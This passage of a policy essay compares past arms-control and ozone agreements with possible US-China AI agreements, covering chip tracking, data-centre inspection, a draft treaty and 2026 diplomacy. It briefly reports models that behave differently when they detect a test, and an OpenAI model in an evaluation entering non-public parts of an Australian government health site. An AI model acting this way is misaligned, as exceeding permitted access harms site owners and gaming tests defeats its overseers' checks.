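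In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) had by then verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes, everything that members had declared. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention counts eight countries that owned these stocks, and most of the weapons were Russian or American. Both countries had nuclear weapons and powerful conventional ones, and soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting in a gas attack. Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons had "lost their significance" once nuclear weapons arrived.

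Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had reason to use gas because he was losing ground to rebels in a civil war. In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Assad agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and hand over his weapons. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but he had kept some back. His forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia, Assad's ally, used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the international investigation that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. Bernard Baruch had wanted to abolish this kind of protection for countries that broke an agreement on nuclear weapons.

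The inspectors never confirmed Assad's declaration. He had listed 26 sites, and they came to suspect about 100 more (Associated Press, 2026). After rebels overthrew him in December 2024, the new government let the inspectors in and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the inspectors found rockets of the type used in Ghouta. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*).

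Inspections achieved more in Syria than the Biological Weapons Convention had in the Soviet Union. They led to the removal of most of Assad's known chemicals and showed other governments that he was probably hiding more, but they could not make those governments act.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. An executive of the American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, told the Senate that the idea was "purely speculative". But Americans more than halved their purchases of aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most of them.

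European governments resisted limits on CFCs for longer. CFC exports mattered to Britain, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. In 1985 scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out.

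President Reagan praised the Montreal Protocol for protecting "the health and well-being of all peoples of the world". Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks the health of Americans better explains why Reagan signed it. Reagan's officials had disagreed about how strict the limits should be until his economic advisers compared the costs with the benefits. The advisers and the Environmental Protection Agency expected the loss of ozone to cause more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165.

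The economist Scott Barrett gives the agency's figures in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). The protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, about 170 times as much. Americans would have gained about $1.4 trillion by making the same cuts even if no other country had joined. Making the cuts was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is likewise Orland's better choice, whatever the other side does, when the danger of a shared race is high enough.

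The United States viewed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, very differently from the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Sunstein compares the two because both dealt with gases that come from many countries, do long-lasting damage and harm people not yet born. One influential estimate, by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, put Kyoto's cost to the United States at about $325 billion and its benefit to Americans at $12 billion. The treaty did not require China or India to cut their emissions. The Senate had voted 95–0 against a treaty of this kind, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. European countries had been cautious about ozone but were keener on Kyoto, whose terms, Sunstein argues, suited many of them better.

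Sunstein's explanation is persuasive but a little too simple. The benefits of saving the ozone layer depended on how much weight officials gave to people who would live a century later, and Sunstein accepts that the high weight they chose may reflect some altruism, though only towards future Americans. Americans had also given up their spray cans years before anyone compared the costs and benefits. Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underrates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss. People could do without one family of gases much more easily than without coal and oil.

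DuPont's change of mind shows how much substitutes mattered. In 1986, after making progress on safer substitutes, it came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. Its motives remain unclear. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue and hurt its reputation, and it probably expected to beat foreign competitors in the market for substitutes. European officials suspected that American companies had developed substitutes in secret. DuPont also wanted as many countries as possible to accept the limits, so that production would not move to those that didn't.

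The protocol dealt with this last problem by restricting trade. Members could not buy CFCs from outsiders, and later could not sell to them, so staying out became more expensive with each new member. Poorer countries had less reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. They got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members agreed on a fund to cover their additional costs. China and India joined only after that agreement. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion.

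Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) describes ozone depletion as a problem in which each country is tempted to let others do the work. This description fits many of the countries that needed aid or the threat of lost trade to act better than it fits the United States.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and the world has stopped making about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. In a 2022 assessment, scientists projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that one banned CFC was declining in the air more slowly than it should have been, and traced much of the excess to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and the emissions soon fell. Scientists could detect this cheating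 by measuring the air, which would not work for a germ laboratory unless something leaked.

### Balloons and blinding lasers

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned countries from dropping bombs from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". The American delegate, William Crozier, persuaded the conference to limit the ban to five years. He argued that balloons could not drop bombs accurately, but that a future aircraft that could do so might shorten wars. The ban expired in 1905. When a second conference renewed it in 1907, France and Germany, which were interested in military aircraft, refused to join. Italy dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911.

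A 1995 treaty banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. The Red Cross had campaigned for it, and the idea of blinding soldiers for life horrified many people. Armies also had other ways to stop an enemy and did not want their own troops blinded. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in 1995, and China joined the treaty although a Chinese company had been offering a blinding laser for sale. Governments kept the lasers they found most useful, which guide weapons and measure distances, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

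### The cases side by side

| Agreement | What states would forgo | National benefit | Substitutes | Checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon bombs, 1899 | Bombing from the air for five years | Small | Artillery | None | Expired as aircraft improved |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic bombs | Safety, if the other side complied | None | International ownership and inspectors | Rejected |
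| Test ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests above ground | Less fallout, fewer new nuclear powers | Underground tests | From a distance | Fallout fell, arms race went on |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The bomb, for all but five members | Neighbours without the bomb | An ally's protection, for some | Inspectors | Nine nuclear powers, fewer than feared |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Germ weapons | Fewer countries with a cheap way to kill millions | Nuclear weapons | None | Secret Soviet programme for 20 years |
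| Missiles in Europe, 1987 | Medium-range missiles on land | More warning time, lower tension | Other missiles | Inspectors | 2,692 missiles destroyed, collapsed in 2019 |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | CFCs | Less skin cancer | New chemicals | Reports and air samples | Nearly complete success |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Poison gas | Less risk of gas attack | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed, Syria cheated |
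| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers made to blind | Protection for a country's own troops | Other weapons | None | Largely kept |

In most of the agreements that lasted, states had a substitute for what they gave up. The Baruch Plan, which failed, asked the most of states and offered no substitute for the bomb. Inspection helped, but it was not the only thing that determined whether states complied. The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspections, while Syria cheated under one of the strictest inspection systems.

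Advanced AI most resembles biological weapons in that a country can easily disguise a dangerous project as a peaceful one, and an accident could harm the country responsible. But a country might gain more by cheating on an AI agreement. The United States could tolerate Soviet cheating because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. If superintelligence would give a country one, a single hidden project could ruin an agreement, and governments would want far better checks before they signed.

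The ozone layer is a good comparison for losing control of AI, because CFCs harmed people everywhere, including in the country that released them. If the United States and China became as sure of AI's dangers as American officials were that ozone loss would cause skin cancer, each might limit its own AI development without waiting for the other. But scientists could measure the ozone hole as it grew, and small violations of the CFC limits did little damage. A single AI system might cause a catastrophe without such a measurable warning.

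Governments could probably still agree to ban a particular AI weapon that few armies depend on, as they did with blinding lasers. If they ban it only because it doesn't work well yet, the ban may last no longer than the one on dropping explosives from balloons.

None of these technologies was worth as much to its makers as AI is. DuPont could give up the 2 percent of its revenue that came from CFCs, but advanced AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI also has far more uses than chemical or biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals with several uses according to their purpose, so a factory may make phosgene for plastics but not for weapons. A similar rule might work against AI made for hacking or for killing people. But it would do little to prevent loss of control, which could also happen with a system built to cure diseases or write software.

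Private companies also own most of the leading AI systems, whereas Nixon could close the army's laboratories with an order. A president who wanted to stop a training run would need a law that allowed it, or the company's consent. DuPont is an encouraging precedent, because it went from disputing the science to supporting a worldwide limit in about a decade, once it had something else to sell. The equivalent for AI would be a system that did the work customers pay for without the danger, and no company has one yet.

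## Could rivals check each other's AI promises?

A US president who could stop a training run in Texas would still want to know whether one was under way in Inner Mongolia. People who think restraint is beneficial need a way to check on rivals, because a government willing to hold back may not dare to until it can see its rival doing the same. Realists also have reason to care, because a state doesn't need to trust a rival if it would notice cheating in time to respond.

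How much checking is enough depends on what each side fears. When Orland's leaders feared mainly the technology, an 18 percent chance that Pell would hold back was enough for them, and rough evidence might give them that much confidence. When they also dreaded being left behind, they needed to be 87 percent sure, which would take very good inspections.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states so rarely let each other's inspectors go wherever they like. Such access could end the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals don't agree to arm less. Those agreements could save much of the money the world spends on its armed forces, which was about $2.7 trillion in 2016.

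Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as how a base is guarded or how little ammunition it has. An agreement therefore needs both what they call transparency, meaning that inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, and security, meaning that inspections don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

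The danger-free version of Orland and Pell's game shows how the two can conflict. Mutual restraint is worth 6 to Pell and racing alone is worth 10. If Orland catches Pell cheating, Orland races too and Pell gets 4. Call the chance of catching Pell in time t. Pell can then expect this from cheating:

10(1 − t) + 4t = 10 − 6t

That is less than 6 only if t is above about 67 percent. If Orland's inspectors also learn secrets, openly breaking the agreement might be worth 4 + 2.5t to Orland. Orland will then keep its word as long as t is below 80 percent, so inspections that catch between 67 and 80 percent of cheating suit both countries. If the secrets are more useful, and breaking the agreement is worth 4 + 4t, Orland will be tempted to break it once t passes 50 percent, and no inspections could be both thorough enough for Orland and safe enough for Pell.

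Iraq was in this position after the 1991 Gulf War. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had hidden the programmes and also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding something, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman believe there would have been no war without this conflict between transparency and security. That may be too confident, since some American officials wanted to remove him anyway.

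Many arms agreements between states needed no inspectors. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of supplies, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar deal succeeded in 1972, once satellites could count the silos.

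The missile treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 needed inspectors. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They eventually designed a sensor for a single Soviet plant. It showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing how the permitted missiles worked.

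### What inspectors would find in a data centre

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where private companies own the sites and a free press has already published much of what inspectors might learn. By that reasoning, inspections would be safer at American data centres than at Chinese ones. But a single data centre may hold bank records, patient files, military work and the weights of an unreleased model. Unlike a battleship, the weights can be copied and taken away, which could give a rival the lead that the agreement was about.

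In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe how states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. This is difficult with AI because both uses may run on the same machines in a data centre. So the most promising tools for AI resemble the missile sensor, in that they would check one fact about a data centre and reveal as little else as possible.

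Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that inspectors have to confirm both that a country has described its declared computing accurately and that it has no undeclared computing elsewhere.

### Finding chips and buildings

Chips are a good place to start checking because few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A registry could be ready fairly soon, but it would also have to cover China's own chip factories.

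It would miss chips already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave about a million untraced.

Software could also check where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), warn that current chips probably aren't secure enough to stop an owner from faking the location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the United States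 could try such methods on the chips it exports, along with video tours of data centres in which a remote auditor directs the camera.

Satellites can already find large data centres without the other country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power). A site of that size needs big cooling towers, which look odd on a fairly small building. One image-recognition program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These limits come from a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

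Even when a data centre is visible, a satellite image is unlikely to show whether it is used for AI. Electricity records help a little, because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores, and the local power company has to hand over the records. A site that a government was trying to hide would be even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a country could put data centres on the seabed, and whether their heat or noise would reveal them.

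### Checking what the machines are doing

Inspectors could visit declared data centres as soon as governments allow it. They could count chips and check power meters, but they couldn't see what happens after they leave. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their own systems, but that these reports can't replace outside checks.

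Researchers are working on ways to check a developer's account of its work. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust to see whether the result matches. They could also compare the electricity a site used with what the declared work should have needed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which a device records a digital fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a site. If challenged, the owner must show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. The inspectors don't need to read the data, but the method can't find undeclared sites.

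Chips could eventually record their own computations. The H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. China would also have to trust circuits in American-designed chips. Ansari thinks the aim should be chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip can be fully tamper-proof against a determined state.

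Shared development might make the tools easier to trust. In November 2026, American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that the United States and China work on such tools in ways both can trust. It also acknowledges that some methods are much less mature than others.

People are the other source of evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using ordinary spying, none of which requires new technology. The results are unpredictable because they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, but no inspectors could visit it, and almost 18 years passed before a defector exposed it. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled after a family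 quarrel.

Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. Suppose satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, electricity records 40 percent and informants 30 percent. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 79 percent, which is above the 67 percent that Orland needed. But the true figure may be lower, because a government that disguises its cooling towers will probably also choose its staff carefully, making the methods more likely to fail together.

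### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to delay superintelligence until people can control it, has combined many of these methods in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and any run above 10²² would need its approval and monitoring. At least two open models available in 2025 had already been trained with four or five times the upper limit. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train another system on that scale.

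The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many H100s were worth only about $500,000 in 2025, but a rough calculation explains why the number is so low. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps half that in practice. At the slower rate, 16 would need about four years to reach the upper limit, while 1,000 would need only 23 days, and satellites would probably miss a site with 1,000. The treaty therefore depends on tracing individual chips.

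At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Coe and Vaynman would expect governments to refuse this kind of inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that it could leak secrets, but reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be much worse.

That reply works only for governments that share the fear. When Orland and Pell's game includes a serious danger, a country that races alone gets −1 even if it is never caught, and openly breaking the agreement leads to −8.5. Neither country then has much reason to cheat or to exploit the other's secrets, so both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements become easier to meet. Two governments that think superintelligence is safe and decisive would find the same treaty intolerable. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist and suggest starting with modest steps to build confidence.

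### Fewer chips, more sites and endless copies

Better algorithms are a serious problem for any limit on computing. Scher and colleagues report that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. Some inventions bring sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the number of operations by a factor of about seven. Developers can also get more ability while staying under a limit by improving an existing model or letting it compute for longer when it answers a question.

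The draft treaty would therefore restrict the research as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage informants. This is the least convincing part of the plan. A researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, and as AI systems do more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to enforce such rules, but warns that studies like it could also help people evade them. Restricting research might delay the problem for some years, which would be valuable if people used the time to learn how to control AI.

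Developers can also divide training among many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion learned numbers across several continents, using ordinary internet connections. The leading models are far larger, but satellites would be little help in finding a project spread across hundreds of small rooms. Tracking the chips would still help, because splitting up the work doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. But it would miss a project that used untraced chips, and perhaps one that used many ordinary gaming processors.

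Copying is harder to rule out, because a finished model is a file. Inspectors may one day be able to prove that a particular machine has erased it, but not that nobody has another copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) lists the difficulty of proving a negative among the main obstacles to checking AI agreements. Scher and colleagues would therefore stop anyone from training dangerous models, and would also limit further training of existing ones. Neither measure can recall open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded.

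Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, though each government would then have to trust that AI.

### Which promises are easiest to check

Governments could begin with a promise other than a limit on training. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a promise needs less checking if a country would gain little by breaking it. The table ranks four promises from easiest to hardest to check.

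| Promise | How well outsiders could check it | What a cheat might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Well for public models, badly for those a company keeps to itself | An earlier launch |
| Limit the size of training runs | Well for the largest sites, badly for small or hidden ones | Possibly a decisive advantage |
| Warn the other side of incidents | Badly, because silence may mean that nothing has happened | Less embarrassment |
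| Keep humans in control of weapons | Very badly | Faster weapons in a war |

Once a model is public, foreign experts can repeat the developer's tests, much as British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in the month it came out. But if the weights are open, they may find a danger too late to act. With a closed model, they also need to know that customers are using the version that passed. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims its tools might one day confirm. Even then, the tests may not measure the right dangers, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

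Outsiders could check much of a country's compliance with a limit on AI training, but if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a small amount of undetected training could matter more than all the training they detect.

Warnings about AI accidents are worth having even though nobody can check whether a rival has withheld one. A government could hide an accident as easily as the Soviet Union hid the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, but it would gain little by doing so. The other side can also often test a warning it receives, for instance by looking for the software flaw it describes. The US-China incident channel described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) could therefore be useful without inspectors.

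Human control of weapons is the hardest of the four to check. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. A drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software an hour after the inspectors left. The software is also likely to be among an army's most closely guarded secrets. Trump and Xi nevertheless chose this promise at Shenzhen, and neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

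## What the United States and China have agreed and refused on AI

The promise in Shenzhen was the second of its kind. In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden gave up nothing, because the United States, Britain and France had already said this about their own weapons in 2022, and Xi gave up little, because there was no sign that China wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. The statement did not cover software used to detect an attack, where a false alarm could start a war even if a human made the final decision.

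### From Lima to Beijing

The two governments began official talks on AI in November 2023, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes part of the trouble to who attended. For a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from AI's risks to politics and trade. Little more cooperation followed the Lima statement until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

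In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it at a summit in South Korea that autumn. The organization would coordinate national rules and help poorer countries obtain AI. Countries with little AI of their own could gain a lot from it, but China would give up nothing. The proposal did not require Chinese companies to hold back any model, and hosting the organization would add to China's influence.

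In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. That position leaves room for deals with Beijing alone.

Trump made the first of these deals in May 2026, when he became the first American president to visit China in nine years. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the visit for giving talks on AI "a more pragmatic framework". The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much. Agreeing to talk required little of either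 leader, though it was slightly awkward for Trump, who had told Americans that beating China was the main thing in AI.

### An alert system without an alarm level

On 20 September, Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The two sides also held their first dialogue on AI under the trade talks that month, the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). An advantage of this arrangement is that trade officials meet often and have their leaders' attention. But a dispute over tariffs could now stop the safety talks too.

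Trump and Xi approved the plan in Washington on 24 September. They agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)" in its fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, calls it AI throughout and places it seventh.

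Neither text defines an incident, and the American term does not narrow the meaning because it covers AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

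In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. Because Australia is an American ally, it had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing might well have suspected an attack, and it is unclear whether Washington would have been required to call Beijing.

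A government may sometimes want to call even if nothing obliges it to. Suppose AI agents from Orland break into a government computer in Pell. Orland counts the embarrassment of admitting this as a loss of $20 million. If Pell mistook the break-in for an attack, its retaliation would cost Orland $2 billion, but a prompt call would prevent this. Orland is better off calling if it sees more than a 1 percent chance of being misunderstood (20 million divided by 2 billion). It would therefore report the most alarming cases out of self-interest but keep quiet about near misses, although Pell's engineers could learn a lot from them. For near misses to be reported too, the two countries would need to agree on a threshold for reporting.

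The channel took little effort to set up, and a government would have to give up some pride to use it. Trump showed no wish to go further. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

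The two armed forces also agreed to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in these agreements. But Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on regular contact between officials and soldiers as an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' friendship.

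### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet described the talks differently. Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the discussions technical, said there was nothing to announce, and added that each government would act in its own interest. Both accounts could be right, since Bessent was describing the outcome he hoped for, while Rubio was describing progress so far.

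Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The public knows of their agreement on military AI mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day. Xinhua's account of the meeting, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not include the agreement. The two governments' accounts also differ on other points.

| | American account | Chinese account |
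|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| **Its subjects** | Risks and benefits; Bessent adds testing before release and human judgment | Risks and benefits |
| **Military AI at Shenzhen** | Humans take part in military decisions | Not mentioned |
| **AI in general at Shenzhen** | American laboratories must keep their lead, says Bessent | Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control; Trump wants cooperation on "super intelligence" |

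The omission doesn't prove that Xi refused the military promise, because official accounts of summits leave out a lot and Chinese officials rarely discuss their weapons in public. Xi's remark about human control is also consistent with the promise. But if a Chinese drone attacked without a human's approval, Beijing could say it had never published any such promise.

Bessent also worded the promise in two ways. He first told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes, then said, according to AsiaOne, that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a single target, while the second could allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets once a general had ordered the operation. The second version would not require the Pentagon to change its policy, which since 2012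 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and already permits some weapons to select targets after a human has launched them.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done before for a foreign leader. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance may not outlast their time in office, since neither leader can bind his successor and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

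The leaders had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, and neither appears to have reported a separate session since, though officials may have met privately. The Korea Times wrote in September that the promise probably referred to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If so, the leaders kept it, since they discussed AI there for part of an hour. On 23 November Brookings, a think tank in Washington, held a public discussion called *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

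Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20, a summit of large economies that Trump is hosting at his Miami golf club. Rubio expects AI to come up there. But trade is more urgent, because the tariff truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 and they have not completed their planned tariff cuts. Other countries may have little influence over the outcome. The Americans cut back the G20's agenda and treated the summit as a backdrop for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

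### What each side kept

The United States has kept the power to deny China advanced chips. It began using that power on a large scale in October 2022, when the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the best AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and the administration banned those too in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the ban to the fast memory that AI chips need.

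In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened further to satisfy export rules. It reversed the decision in July and soon asked for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. In December Trump decided to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for 25 percent.

American officials linked the change of mind in July 2025 to a deal on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. China dominates the supply and had restricted exports in response to Trump's tariffs. Washington was therefore willing to trade access to chips for minerals and money. It has not publicly offered chips in return for a Chinese promise on safety.

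On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new measures cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent access to chips they may not import. Bessent, who had disagreed with the commerce secretary over chips, said afterwards that the "proper chip restrictions" would be in place. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the countries' improved relations.

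Separating chips from safety may have helped the talks, though the timing might look like bad faith. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a nuclear test ban only after they left out underground tests, the subject they could not settle. If the United States had let China make the alert system conditional on chips, there might be no alert system. The drawback is that chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for a Chinese concession.

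China kept its rare earths and is preparing its own export controls on AI. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover a Chinese company that installed a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who used the model through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

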